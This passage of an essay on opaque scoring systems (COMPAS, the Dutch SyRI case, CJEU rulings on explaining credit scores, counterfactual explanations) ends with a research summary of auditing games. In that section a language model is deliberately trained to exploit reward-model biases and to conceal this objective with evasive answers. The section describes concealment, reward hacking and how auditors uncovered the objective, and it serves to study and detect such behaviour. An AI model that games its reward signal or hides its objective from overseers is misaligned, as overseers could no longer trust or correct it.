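In a group of N people, Np reoffend, and the score correctly labels Np × (1 − FNR) of them high-risk. For every correct label there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. With a PPV of 0.6, for example, there are 0.4/0.6, or two wrong labels for every three correct ones. Multiplying gives the number of people wrongly labelled high-risk. Dividing that number by N(1 − p), the number who do not reoffend, gives the false positive rate:

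FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a risk score has a positive predictive value (PPV) of 0.6 and a false negative rate (FNR) of 0.35 for two groups of 1,200 people each, but 50 percent of the first group reoffend and 40 percent of the second do.

| | Group with p = 0.5 | Group with p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 600 | 480 |
| Of these, labelled high-risk | 390 | 312 |
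| All people labelled high-risk | 650 | 520 |
| Wrongly labelled high-risk | 260 | 208 |
| People who do not reoffend | 600 | 720 |
| False positive rate | 260/600 = 0.43 | 208/720 = 0.29 |

A high-risk label is equally likely to be correct in both groups, and the score misses the same share of reoffenders in both. Yet someone who will not reoffend has a 43 percent chance of a high-risk label in the first group and a 29 percent chance in the second. Since PPV and FNR are equal, the whole difference comes from p/(1 − p), which is 1 for the first group and about 0.67 for the second.

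Lowering the first group's false positive rate to 0.29 would make the groups differ in another way. If the PPV stays at 0.6, the score has to miss 57 percent of that group's reoffenders instead of 35 percent. If it still misses only 35 percent, its PPV has to rise to about 0.69, so a high-risk label would mean a higher risk in one group than in the other. Only perfect predictions, equal base rates or a score that flags no reoffenders would avoid the problem. In Broward County the miss rates also differed, which made the gap in false positives larger.

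The calculation shows that people have to choose which kind of equality matters more, even if the formula is public, but it doesn't show that COMPAS was fair. A judge wants to know what a score of eight means, while a defendant who will never commit another crime cares more about his chance of getting an eight by mistake.

The base rates may also mislead, because the records count new charges, not new crimes. Suppose half of each group reoffend, but police catch all the reoffenders in one group and only four out of five in the other. The recorded rates would then be 0.5 and 0.4, as in the table, even though both groups reoffend equally often. A score could predict these records equally well for both groups and still overstate the first group's risk relative to the second's, much as the health programme's accurate cost predictions understated how sick its Black patients were.

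### What the results could not show

A newsroom with a good records request could calculate the error rates without Northpointe's formula, using only scores, later charges and each person's race. Anyone who disputes the rates can repeat the count. The system was therefore transparent enough for the newsroom to see how its errors were distributed.

COMPAS was too opaque to show what caused its scores. Using a statistical model, the journalists also found that race still made a difference to the score after they allowed for age, gender and criminal history. Cynthia Rudin, Caroline Wang and Beau Coker disputed this in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (2020). They tried to reconstruct part of COMPAS from the same data and found that its scores don't seem to change linearly with age, contrary to the company's own description. Once they accounted for a nonlinear effect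 of age, the scores did not necessarily depend on race except through age and criminal history. In their view, the journalists had made a wrong assumption about a formula they couldn't see.

Rudin and her co-authors' own reconstruction has the same limitation. They did not have the answers to most of the COMPAS questionnaire, so they could show only that race need not play a separate role. They also found people with long criminal records and low scores. Typing errors might explain these scores, or the formula itself might, and only someone with the formula and the complete inputs could tell which.

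Their criticism doesn't affect the false positive rates, which require no assumption about age. The difference in error rates is real, and the dispute is about what caused it and whether it is unfair. Symons and Alvarado (2022) therefore go too far when they write, in *Epistemic Injustice and Data Science Technologies*, that the method behind the charge of racial bias turned out to be faulty.

Abrahamson cited a study in which a model using only four facts (gender, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests) performed as well as COMPAS. This finding weakens the case for secrecy, which might be easier to defend if it brought greater accuracy. If the finding holds for other populations, courts could use a score that a defendant can work out by hand.

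### Glenn Rodriguez's parole hearing

Symons and Alvarado focus mainly on how an opaque score affects someone's standing as a person who knows things. Their main example is Glenn Rodriguez, a prisoner in New York with a model record of rehabilitation. The parole board denied him parole, citing his COMPAS score.

Rodriguez compared his answers and score with those of other prisoners and worked out that the evaluator's answer to one question had probably raised his score. His supervisor agreed and wrote to the prison system to ask for a reassessment, but nothing changed. Because the weights were secret, neither man could prove how much the answer had mattered, and Symons and Alvarado acknowledge that they can't tell either.

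Symons and Alvarado use two ideas from Miranda Fricker. In testimonial injustice, people give someone's word less credit than it deserves because of who the person is. In hermeneutical injustice, unjust social conditions leave people without the concepts they need to understand a wrong against them, as happened to victims of sexual harassment before the term existed. Symons and Alvarado think that Rodriguez suffered hermeneutical injustice until he worked out what had happened, and that the system then wronged his supervisor by giving the score more weight than the supervisor's word.

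The second idea doesn't quite fit Rodriguez. He had the concept he needed, that of a mistake, but he lacked information. Symons and Alvarado are more convincing when they compare him with the officials. Being unable to see how COMPAS worked was a serious injustice for him but only a mild handicap for the members of the parole board, who had chosen to use it and weren't kept in prison by its errors.

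Symons and Alvarado argue that this kind of wrong can also happen to people who are neither poor nor facing prison. In an invented case, a university dean refuses to match a rival's offer to an art historian because commercial software has calculated that losing her won't hurt the university's reputation. The head of her department disagrees because he knows that exhibition catalogues count for far more than citations in art history, but he can't find out whether the software takes this into account. If the dean had hired a consultant who knew nothing about art history, the department head could at least have asked about the consultant's criteria. In their view, the dean wrongs the department head by assuming that the software's assessment is better than his when neither of them can check. They don't claim that it must be worse.

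### What the Dutch state withheld

Rodriguez at least knew he had a score, whereas people in the Netherlands could come under suspicion without being told. SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie, or system risk indication) allowed municipalities, the tax authority, benefit agencies and other public bodies to combine their files and look for signs of benefit fraud, tax fraud or breaches of labour law. A match could lead to a risk report, which marked a person as worth investigating. Officials could keep the report on a register for two years and did not have to tell the person about it unless she asked.

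Several civil society groups and two individuals took the state to court, and a trade union federation joined them. According to ASIL (the American Society of International Law), Philip Alston, then the United Nations special rapporteur on extreme poverty, submitted a brief warning of threats to human rights, especially those of the poorest.

The state told The Hague District Court (2020) that SyRI was a simple decision tree that compared facts already on file. Each risk indicator was worth a number of points, with more points for less likely ones, and a total below a fixed cut-off did not count as a potential hit. The public had seen only a few examples of indicators, such as a person having several lock-up garages in a neighbourhood and registering multiple vehicles within a short time.

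A man who repairs his relatives' cars might fit that description. To challenge a report, he would need to know that the garages and vehicles had counted against him, how many points they were worth and what the cut-off was. The state kept all of this secret, along with the data it used in each project. It also gave the court no evidence for its claim that inspectors had validated the model. The claimants suspected that SyRI used deep learning. The government said it didn't, and the court worked on the assumption that this was true, but noted that the law would have allowed it.

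The state explained that people who knew the indicators could adapt their behaviour. This is a reasonable worry about some indicators, since a fraudster could easily rent his garages under different names. It is a weaker reason for hiding an indicator close to the offence itself, such as undeclared savings, because someone who adapts by declaring them has stopped committing fraud. It also does little to explain why the state gave the judges nothing they could verify, since a confidential inspection might have protected the indicators and still allowed somebody outside the government to check them.

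### Why the Dutch court found a breach

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life. A state may interfere with it only if the interference has a basis in law and is necessary in a democratic society for a purpose such as the country's economic wellbeing. To be necessary, the interference must strike a fair balance between the benefit to the community and the harm to the people affected.

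The Hague District Court agreed with the state that fighting fraud was a pressing need. Undisputed estimates put social security fraud at 153 million euros and welfare fraud at between half a billion and one billion euros. The court also rejected the claimants' view that the state first had to prove that SyRI was effective.

The state lost because the court could not conclude, without insight into the indicators and the model, that the intrusion would always be proportionate. The court was particularly concerned about discrimination. The state had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts, and the system might have connected people with fraud because of low income or an immigrant background. Officials checked the matches for errors before issuing reports, but nobody outside could see how they made the final selection. The court found that nobody could verify that SyRI didn't discriminate,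 but it did not find that it did.

The Dutch court also criticised how much data the system could use. The law listed 17 categories, and the judges found it hard to imagine any personal data that fell outside them. Each agency decided whether its own files were necessary for a project, but no independent body reviewed all the files together beforehand. The court ruled that the legislation had no binding effect. It did not decide whether risk reports were automated decisions under European data protection law.

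The ruling did not require the state to publish the model. The court referred to a lack of insight "without further legal safeguards to compensate", which suggests that it might have accepted another safeguard instead, perhaps an independent review before each project.

The two courts responded so differently partly because the burden of proof lay on opposite sides. Loomis had to show by clear and convincing evidence that the judge had relied on an improper factor, while the Dutch state had to justify its interference with private life. Whatever nobody knew about the systems therefore counted against Loomis in the COMPAS case and against the state in the SyRI case. The facts also differed, since Loomis had seen his score and could answer it in court, and his judge had given other reasons for the sentence.

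The Dutch judges reached a sound normative verdict against SyRI without seeing its indicators or model, which would be impossible if the strong claim were true. But to find SyRI justified, they would have had to examine both themselves or have good reason to trust someone who had.

### Whether public authority owes people reasons

Both cases involve a state using its power over people, and some philosophers and lawyers think this creates a special duty to explain. Seth Lazar uses the term "automatic authorities" for systems that determine what people may know, what they may have and what options are open to them. He thinks the people who design and use these systems owe the public enough explanation for a reasonable person to work out whether the power over her is legitimate.

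Abiri (2026) builds on this argument in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, calling opacity a defect in legitimacy whether it comes from a company's secrecy or a model's complexity. He argues that people who can't see why an authority acted will experience even a correct decision as arbitrary. He cites Tom Tyler's finding that people are more willing to accept decisions that go against them if the authorities explain themselves, listen and treat them with respect. Where accounting for every calculation isn't feasible, Abiri suggests that an authority could instead publish the principles a system follows, send short letters with reasons when a decision has serious consequences, and offer to review the decision.

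Abiri uses "legitimacy" to mean people's belief that an authority has the right to act, and that belief can be wrong. He cites a study in China in which the outward forms of law made even online censorship seem more legitimate to the people surveyed. A government could similarly get people to accept a bad risk score by sending them a polite letter. Abiri's argument shows why a state that wants cooperation should give reasons, but it doesn't show that the state owes anyone those reasons.

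Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Respecting Persons, What We Owe Them*, offer a moral basis for such a duty. They hold that an action is permissible only if it follows principles that everyone subject to it could reasonably endorse. Their example is a system that rated teachers in Washington, DC, partly by their pupils' test scores. In 2010 the city fired teachers whose ratings were in roughly the bottom 2 percent. According to the American Statistical Association, studies find that teachers account for only about 1 to 14 percent of the variation in pupils' test scores. Rubel and colleagues point out that the system's errors may have been spread evenly among teachers, so it wasn't obviously unfair. They still think the city wronged the teachers it fired, because nobody could reasonably endorse losing a job on such weak evidence.

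This test connects the two kinds of assessment, because whether a teacher could reasonably endorse a system depends partly on how well it works. But applying the test doesn't always require looking inside the system. The teachers' complaint relies on published facts about test scores.

A serious objection to the whole argument is that a government can have good public reasons for using a tool that nobody can see inside. Drivers don't know how a police breath test works, but the state can show them that it is accurate, and most people would accept that as a reason to use it. The Wisconsin justices observed that decisions about treatment and supervision have often rested on a judge's intuition, which no one can inspect either. If a secret score predicts better than intuition, refusing to use it could mean more needless prison terms and more victims of crime. On this view, the state owes people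 only evidence that its tools work and an explanation of why it uses them.

A judge may not know everything that influenced her, but she has to state her reasons, and a higher court can overturn the sentence if they are bad. This weakens the comparison with judges. The other part of the objection is harder to answer, and it rightly shows that a duty to give reasons doesn't require publishing every weight. But evidence about a tool's general accuracy doesn't help someone whose case contains an error. A driver can ask for a blood test to check the result. Rodriguez needed to know how much one answer had added to his score, and someone with the power to correct it.

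An explanation alone would not have given him that power. Stamboliev (2023), in *Proposing a Postcritical AI Literacy*, makes this point about a different Dutch system, which the tax authorities used between 2013 and 2019 to look for fraud in childcare benefits. It treated people without Dutch nationality, or with dual nationality, as a higher risk, and false accusations drove thousands of carers into poverty. She thinks calls for explainable algorithms distract from the question of who decides what to explain and who can act on the explanation. Kroll's argument about unequal power is similar. Rodriguez had already found the likely error and convinced his supervisor, but the people in charge of the score did nothing.

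The objection also depends on somebody having tested the system. A New York study found that COMPAS predicted new offences satisfactorily. In California, a 2007 review found little evidence that it worked, while a 2010 study found that the general scale met the usual standard but the violence scale did not. Wisconsin had not completed its own study when the judge sentenced Loomis, so Loomis could see neither the formula nor any evidence that it worked for people in his state.

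## A refused phone contract and the right to an explanation

The Wisconsin court let a company keep the workings of its risk score secret from the man it had scored. People in the European Union have stronger rights, at least when no human takes part in the decision. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, they can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The GDPR doesn't specify what makes information meaningful, and a formula that a statistician understands might mean nothing to a phone customer. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) settled much of this question in 2025, in a case about a phone contract for ten euros a month.

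### A very good score and a refusal

In the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company refused to give a customer, identified only as CK, a contract because an automated assessment had found her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which sells such assessments, had carried it out.

The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic to CK. The company went to court, arguing that a trade secret excused it from telling her more than it already had. It had given her a score and told her that certain social and demographic facts about her had received "equal weighting". In October 2019 an Austrian federal court ruled that this wasn't enough for her to understand how the score came about. The ruling became final, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, refused because it considered that Dun & Bradstreet had met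 its obligation, although the company had told CK nothing new since the ruling.

CK challenged the city's refusal in the Vienna Administrative Court, which appointed an expert to work out what the company had to hand over. The expert listed four things:

- the personal data used for each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that the company had assigned to her for each factor
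- the intervals within which different data receive the same value

The expert also wanted CK to receive a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so she could check that the company had told her the truth. There was reason to doubt it because, according to the information she had received, her credit standing was very good, yet the phone company had treated her as unable to pay ten euros a month. The short, non-mathematical explanation she had received apparently didn't describe the calculation that led to the refusal.

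### When a score counts as a decision

The right to an account of the logic applies to automated decisions, so a credit agency can argue that it only supplies a number. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, took this position in the case that led to the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had turned down a woman, identified in the judgment as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. The agency gave her her score and described its methods in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its business customers made the actual decisions.

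The German court that referred the case saw a gap in the law. If the lender alone made a decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score to OQ, and the lender couldn't explain it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

The CJEU closed this gap by ruling that a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it to make, carry out or end a contract, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, points out that the ruling relied on the German court's factual finding that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. An agency whose customers often ignored its scores might therefore have a defence.

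Once a score counts as a decision, Article 22 of the GDPR applies. It covers decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. Such decisions are allowed only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can request human intervention, give her own view and contest the decision. The ruling against SCHUFA didn't settle how much information she must be given before she does so, so the Vienna court did not withdraw its questions in CK's case.

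### What makes information meaningful

The CJEU began by comparing translations of the GDPR. The Dutch and Portuguese versions use words for "useful" where the English has "meaningful", the Romanian one uses "relevant", and the Spanish and Polish ones stress importance. The court treated these meanings as complementary. It then concluded that the main purpose of the information is to let people give their view of a decision and contest it. They can't do that properly without understanding the reasons, so the court held that the GDPR gives them "a genuine right to an explanation".

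A company must therefore explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to a person's data. The explanation has to be concise and in plain language, and she must be able to tell which of her data the company used. A complex formula isn't enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step, because she could not be expected to understand either. The court also ruled that complexity doesn't excuse a company from explaining. It suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

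This makes the company responsible for giving an explanation that a customer without technical training can understand. It can't send her a page of algebra and blame her for not following it. The formula in the invented loan scorecard might just be acceptable, because it is simple and has only three weights. A formula with hundreds of terms would not be, even though an expert could learn far more from it.

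However, a customer who gets only a simple explanation may be unable to tell that it is false. CK could understand "equal weighting", but understanding it was not enough to check whether it was true. The court partly addressed this with the words "actually applied". If Dun & Bradstreet had produced two different results for her, it had to explain the difference. The GDPR separately gives her the right to see her own data, including the credit profile that the phone company used, and to check that the data are correct.

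Trade secrets can limit what she sees, but the company has to give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much to pass on. An Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret was therefore incompatible with the GDPR. In the COMPAS and SyRI cases, by contrast, the judges never saw the secret information.

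This division of labour is sensible because someone with expertise can examine the formula while the customer gets an explanation she can use. But it depends on officials doing their part, and in CK's case the city had already refused to enforce a final ruling, saying the company had done enough.

### The law in late 2026

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. Member states seem to have moved away from that change. A May draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), still describes Article 22 as a right not to be subject to purely automated decisions. The draft would also let a company automate a decision that is necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it, which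 might help phone companies defend automatic credit checks.

The EU member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). According to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), a company could treat a request for data as excessive if it can show "an abusive intention", for example when someone sends many near-identical requests only to cause harm.

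The Commission's proposal could go further and restrict requests made for purposes other than data protection, such as collecting evidence against an employer. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* gives the example of drivers for Uber and Ola, who used the GDPR to find out how the companies' systems affected their work. In 2023, an Amsterdam appeal court ordered both companies to disclose data and information about some automated decisions. Researchers at the European Trade Union Institute think the proposal would make such results harder to get.

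None of these changes to the GDPR was law by early November 2026, so the CJEU's reading of the right to an explanation still applied. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reported in October that negotiations would start only once the European Parliament had its own position. A separate part of the package had already taken effect. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act to December 2027 and August 2028, according to Clubic's *EDRi : « On a l’impression que la Commission écoute davantage*.

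### What would have changed the result

A counterfactual explanation describes how different data would have changed a result. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed this kind of explanation for automated decisions in 2017. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) describe how a computer usually finds one, by searching for the smallest change to a person's data that would reverse the decision. The search only requires running the model repeatedly, so nobody needs to look inside the model.

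The applicant whom the invented scorecard refused has an income of 35,000 euros, two years at her address and a missed payment that really belongs to another customer. She scores 330 points and needs 380. With no missed payment recorded, her score would be:

300 + 2 × 35 + 10 × 2 − 60 × 0 = 390

The bank could then write to her, "If your file showed no missed payments, we would have approved your loan." She would learn that the bank refused the loan because her file shows a missed payment. Since she has never missed one, she would know which entry to dispute without seeing the formula.

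But other changes would also have got her the loan. To find the smallest, the computer has to put euros, years and missed payments on a common scale, for example by dividing each change by the typical difference between applicants. Suppose applicants typically differ by 15,000 euros of income, 5 years at an address and 0.5 missed payments.

| Change to her file | New score | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|
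| Income of 60,000 euros instead of 35,000 | 380 | 25/15 = 1.67 |
| Seven years at her address instead of two | 380 | 5/5 = 1.00 |
| No missed payment instead of one | 390 | 1/0.5 = 2.00 |

On this scale, the smallest change is five more years at her address. If the bank reports only that change, she may decide to stay where she is and apply again later, and she'll never find out about the mistake. If applicants typically differed by only two years at an address, the same five years would have a size of 2.5. A higher income would then be the smallest change, and the bank would tell her to earn more. All three explanations are true, but only the one about the missed payment exposes the mistake.

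Many counterfactuals can be true of the same decision, and Huang and Grote call this the Rashomon problem. The counterfactual a person should receive depends on what she wants it for.

### Justification, recourse and contestability

Huang and Grote distinguish three purposes of explanations. One is justification, which concerns whether anyone should use the model at all. It covers everyone the model might affect, and includes whether the model is reliable and fair and whether its target variable measures the right thing. Huang and Grote don't expect ordinary people to check this. Experts have to produce the evidence, and the public is entitled to an assurance that it exists and meets proper standards.

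Recourse means telling someone what she could do to get a better decision next time. A rejected job applicant might learn that one more internship would have got her an interview. The advice is useful only if it concerns something she can change, so "If you were three years younger" would not help her. Even then, it may not tell her how to make the change or what else would change as a result. For example, someone who moves to a better-paid job in another city gains points on the invented scorecard for income but loses them for years at an address.

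Contestability means that she has information she can use to demand that a past decision be revoked. Huang and Grote also include demands for a review or correction. She doesn't have to prove that the decision was wrong, but her evidence should show a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review.

Recourse assumes that the decision was fine and that both sides want to cooperate. Someone who contests a decision assumes it was wrong, and the company may prefer that she doesn't find the error. She also needs different counterfactuals. The loan applicant can't undo a missed payment, so the counterfactual about it is useless as advice, but she needs it for a complaint. Similarly, CK can't change her date of birth, but if a different one would have got her the phone contract, she might have good grounds to object.

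A company that wants to avoid complaints could therefore send every rejected customer a friendly tip. This seems to fall short of the CJEU's ruling, which treats contesting the decision as a main purpose of the explanation. But in its suggestion about different data, the court doesn't specify which data the company should vary.

For simplicity, Huang and Grote consider only decisions made entirely by a computer. When an employee makes the final decision, the applicant also needs to know what the employee did with the computer's output. The employee may have misused a good prediction or corrected a bad one.

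### Errors that counterfactuals reveal or miss

Counterfactuals reveal discrimination better than any other kind of error. A rejected applicant needs no statistics to understand "If you were white, we would have offered you an interview", and that statement alone may be enough for her to demand a review. Huang and Grote think she should be able to use it even if some smaller change, such as another year of experience, would also have got her the interview. The company's main reason for rejecting her doesn't matter either, as long as a different race alone would have changed the result.

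In other cases, people need to know more than the counterfactual to contest a decision. Employers rejected Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, for low-skilled service jobs with the help of an algorithm that used a personality test. With a better test result, he would have got an interview. To base a complaint on this counterfactual, he also had to show that his illness had lowered his result but didn't matter for the job. He had reports from earlier jobs to support him. The same explanation would be less help to an applicant who had the same score but no such reports.

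Discrimination can also depend on a combination of characteristics. A black woman who was refused an interview might also have been refused as a white woman or as a black man, but not as a white man. With three yes-or-no characteristics, there are seven combinations of changes to check, and with ten there are 1,023. A company that chooses which ones to report can leave out the embarrassing ones, a practice that Emily Sullivan and Atoosa Kasirzadeh call "explanation hacking".

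Checking every combination would not reveal all discrimination either. The invented scorecard does not include country of birth, so changing an applicant's birthplace leaves her score the same, even if the points for years at an address put migrants at a disadvantage. An examiner would find that disadvantage by comparing groups, which is a matter of justification. Comparing groups can also miss discrimination, since a model that treats groups equally on average may still treat one person badly because of her race.

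Huang and Grote also consider a model that works well in general but not for one person. In their example, a hospital predicts that a man called Yaojun has a high risk of chronic fatigue, and tells him the risk would not be high if he weren't vegan. The pattern is reasonable, because vegan diets often contain less iron and a lack of iron can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder in which patients tend to have too much iron. If the model is right about 95 percent of people, he has good reason to think he is among the other 5 percent. To see this, he has to know about iron in vegan diets, anaemia and his own illness, none of which the explanation mentions.

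Mistakes in the data are easier to understand but may be harder to find this way. In another of their examples, a bank refuses a woman called Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her debts in relation to her income. If the bank tells her that it would have accepted a ratio below a certain figure, she can calculate that hers is already below it. But the mistake could be anywhere in her file, and the bank may not choose the counterfactual that exposes it. Huang and Grote recommend asking her to confirm that her record is correct. The CJEU's separate right of access to one's own data may help Aisha more than any explanation of the model. That access would also have been enough for the loan applicant to spot the missed payment, though she would still need to know how much it mattered.

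### Letting people ask more than once

Since no single counterfactual suits everyone, Huang and Grote propose letting people choose their own and test several on the model. Behm could have asked what would have happened if he had done better on the personality test, and then if he had been of a different race. The loan applicant could ask in turn about the missed payment, her income and her address. This would make it harder for a company to select only harmless explanations. It would also use knowledge that only the person has, such as Behm's knowledge of his medical history.

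The number of questions has to be limited, because the answers can reveal other people's data or the model itself. Suppose the bank answers each question with a new score from the scorecard. The applicant learns that an extra thousand euros of income adds 2 points, an extra year at the address adds 10, and removing the missed payment adds 60. From these three answers and her original 330 points, she can work out the whole formula, including the starting value of 300. Reporting only "approved" or "refused" would reveal less, but enough answers would still show her which applicants the bank accepts.

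A person who can ask only a limited number of questions has to choose them well. She could begin with the explanation she finds most plausible, or ask about several different subjects. Huang and Grote compare her to a patient with an unexplained headache who is asked what has changed in her life recently. The patient knows her own life better than anyone, but may not realise which part of it matters.

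Huang and Grote suggest two kinds of help. One is an extended model card. Model cards are short public documents about a model's performance, and the extended version could also list the factors that usually matter most. The other, which they take from the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, is a case worker who knows the law, the statistics and the field. A case worker who had read about Behm's illness and his earlier jobs could have told him to ask about the personality test. Huang and Grote present this as one possible arrangement and accept that cost, privacy or efficiency may count against it.

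### Vredenburgh's argument and its critics

In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), Vredenburgh argues that people have a moral right to explanations of automated decisions. According to Huang and Grote, she bases this right on an interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy, which involves knowing enough to stand up for oneself. Being able to contest a decision is central to this. People also need to understand an institution's rules well enough to plan their lives around them, so a bank may owe an explanation even to someone it has rightly refused. Some other philosophers accept the right but doubt that self-advocacy is enough to justify it.

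Thomas Grote and Norbert Paulo (2025) object that people need both statistical literacy and knowledge of the field to interpret explanations of algorithms correctly. Most people lack both, so a right to explanations would do them little good. Grote and Paulo prefer something like the regulation of medicine, with independent institutions establishing that models are safe.

Counterfactuals partly answer this objection. Sometime between the ages of five and twelve, children become able to reason about how past events could have gone differently, so most adults can understand a phrase like "if your file showed no missed payments". But as Yaojun's case shows, someone can understand the phrase without recognising what it is evidence of. Grote, a co-author of both papers, concedes in the one he wrote with Huang that contesting a decision often takes legal, medical or statistical expertise.

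A better reply may be that people can exercise a right with help. Defendants have a right to hear the evidence against them even if they need a lawyer to make sense of it. Independent testing also can't always replace explanations, because even a regulator-approved scorecard would refuse the loan applicant over somebody else's missed payment.

Other critics think the right holds institutions to too high a standard. Huang and Grote attribute this view to E. Taylor's *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* (2024) and to Karlan and Kugelberg's *No Right to an Explanation* (2025). Service companies, public authorities and even good scientists don't normally meet the standard of transparency that the right seems to require. Taylor also doubts that explanations of algorithms always identify what made the difference to an outcome. Taylor would focus instead on how these systems affect society,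 while Karlan and Kugelberg reject the right altogether.

The CJEU's version of the right is more modest than this objection implies, since it requires a short, plain account and not the full algorithm. A single counterfactual also takes little work to produce, and under certain conditions it identifies what made the difference. The cost rises once people can ask several questions and get help from a case worker. For a phone contract at ten euros a month, an hour of a case worker's time could easily cost more than the contract is worth. It seems reasonable to start with the cheaper steps, such as showing people their records and answering a few questions, and to keep case workers for decisions about jobs, homes or benefits. Huang and Grote leave open how much cost is tolerable, but point out that the critics' alternatives give individuals no part in challenging decisions about themselves.

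### A double standard for machines and people

John Zerilli and his co-authors asked in 2019 whether people hold algorithms to a higher standard of transparency than they hold each other. The law does treat the two differently, since Article 22 would not have applied if a shop assistant had turned CK away because she looked unreliable. The assistant might have given no reason, or not the real one. Stricter requirements for algorithms could lead companies to keep a worse human procedure just because it requires less explanation.

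The double standard could also be removed by asking more of people. But some differences may justify asking more of a credit agency than of a shop assistant. A shop assistant's prejudice affects the customers of one shop, whereas a mistake in a credit agency's files can affect how someone is treated by every company that buys its scores. CK could at least have argued with the assistant. When a score comes from outside, the company that turns a customer away may not know the reason itself, as the German court noted in OQ's case.

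A bank can also rerun its scorecard with only one entry changed, such as the customer's sex, to see whether the result changes. Nobody can test a shop assistant this way, because the assistant can't forget a customer and meet her again as a man. Expecting this test of computers but not of people is a double standard only in the sense that we expect from each what it can provide.

The objection raises a more troubling problem about incentives. If only fully automated decisions require an explanation, a company can avoid explaining its decisions by employing someone to approve whatever the computer recommends. The SCHUFA ruling makes this tactic less useful when the score comes from an outside agency, because a score that the company relies on heavily still counts as an automated decision.

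## Auditors looking for a language model's hidden objective

A credit agency knows what its model is supposed to predict, even if it won't tell its customers. A large language model is a neural network that learns to write from vast amounts of text. Its developers have all its weights but may still not know whether its answers serve its users or some other end that training happened to reward.

In 2025 Samuel Marks and co-authors at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, trained a language model to pursue an objective that its answers would not disclose, and asked four teams of people to find it. Three teams did, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). "Objective" here means a goal that accounts for a model's behaviour across many situations, including new ones, and doesn't imply that the model wants anything.

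### How the researchers planted the objective

Developers usually finish training a language model by having people rate its answers. People can't rate millions of answers, so a second system, the reward model, learns to predict their ratings. Developers then train the language model to make answers with high predicted ratings more likely. The reward model is a proxy for what people approve of and, like the cost target in the health programme, can be systematically wrong. If it overrates answers with lists, the language model will learn to write lists.

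Marks and co-authors trained their model to exploit such errors. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the procedure on Llama 3.3, a model that anyone can download, and describe three stages:

1. The model learns from computer-written documents about 52 biases that reward models supposedly have. For instance, they are said to prefer recipes with chocolate and answers that recommend bottled water.
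2. The model learns from answers that exploit these biases.
3. The model learns to hide what it is doing. The researchers collect conversations designed to extract a confession and train the model to give evasive answers instead.

The third stage is consistent with the objective, because one of the 52 biases is to give a very low rating to any answer that admits to flaws in this kind of training. Concealment is therefore another way to get a high rating.

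The replication left five biases out of the second stage to check that the model had learned more than a list of habits. The model exploited those biases as well, although they had appeared only in the documents. A single objective of doing whatever reward models overrate explains this better than separate habits do.

Asking the model doesn't settle the matter. In one test conversation, an answer about photosynthesis gave an efficiency of 3.5 percent "or roughly 1:28 odds" and recommended documentaries. When the user asked why, the model cited biases in reward models if it had not yet gone through the third stage of training. After that stage, it said that odds are a helpful way to express probabilities.

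### Four levels of access

Auditors with black-box access work only with the text that goes into a model and the text that comes out. Those with white-box access can also examine what happens in between. The auditing game used both kinds of access. Access also varies within each kind, which affects what an auditor can find.

| Access | What an auditor can do | What this might turn up |
|---|---|---|
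| Ordinary chat | Ask questions and look for odd habits | Chocolate in recipes that don't need it |
| Control over the whole text | Write the start of the model's answer, or have it write the user's next message | Remarks about reward models that its normal answers avoid |
| Training data | Search the documents the model learned from | Descriptions of the biases |
| Internal state | Record which patterns are active as the model writes | One pattern that accompanies chocolate, odds and film tips alike |

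The second level works because the model learned to hide its objective when answering as the assistant, but might not hide it in another role. Marks and co-authors found that 1.2 percent of the messages the model wrote as the user contained information about the biases. When they had it complete a sentence about "the assistant" in the third person, 11.4 percent of the completions did. In the Llama replication, both rates fell almost to zero after the third stage.

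Three successes among four teams can't show how much each level of access helps, because a team with more access may also have been more skilled. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* points out that auditors vary in skill and that recruiting enough experts for meaningful statistics is nearly impossible. A team also can't play the same game twice, because it would already know the answer.

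### How a sparse autoencoder exposes features

*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) notes that teams in the original game found the objective partly by examining the output of sparse autoencoders. At each word, a language model's internal state is a list of thousands of numbers. A single number means little, because each concept affects many numbers and each number reflects many concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns a large dictionary of patterns, called features, and rewrites each list as the sum of a few of them.

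Suppose the state consists of only three numbers, (3, 1, 2), and the dictionary has four features: A = (1, 0, 1), B = (1, 1, 0), C = (0, 1, 1) and D = (1, 0, 0). Two ways of rebuilding the state are:

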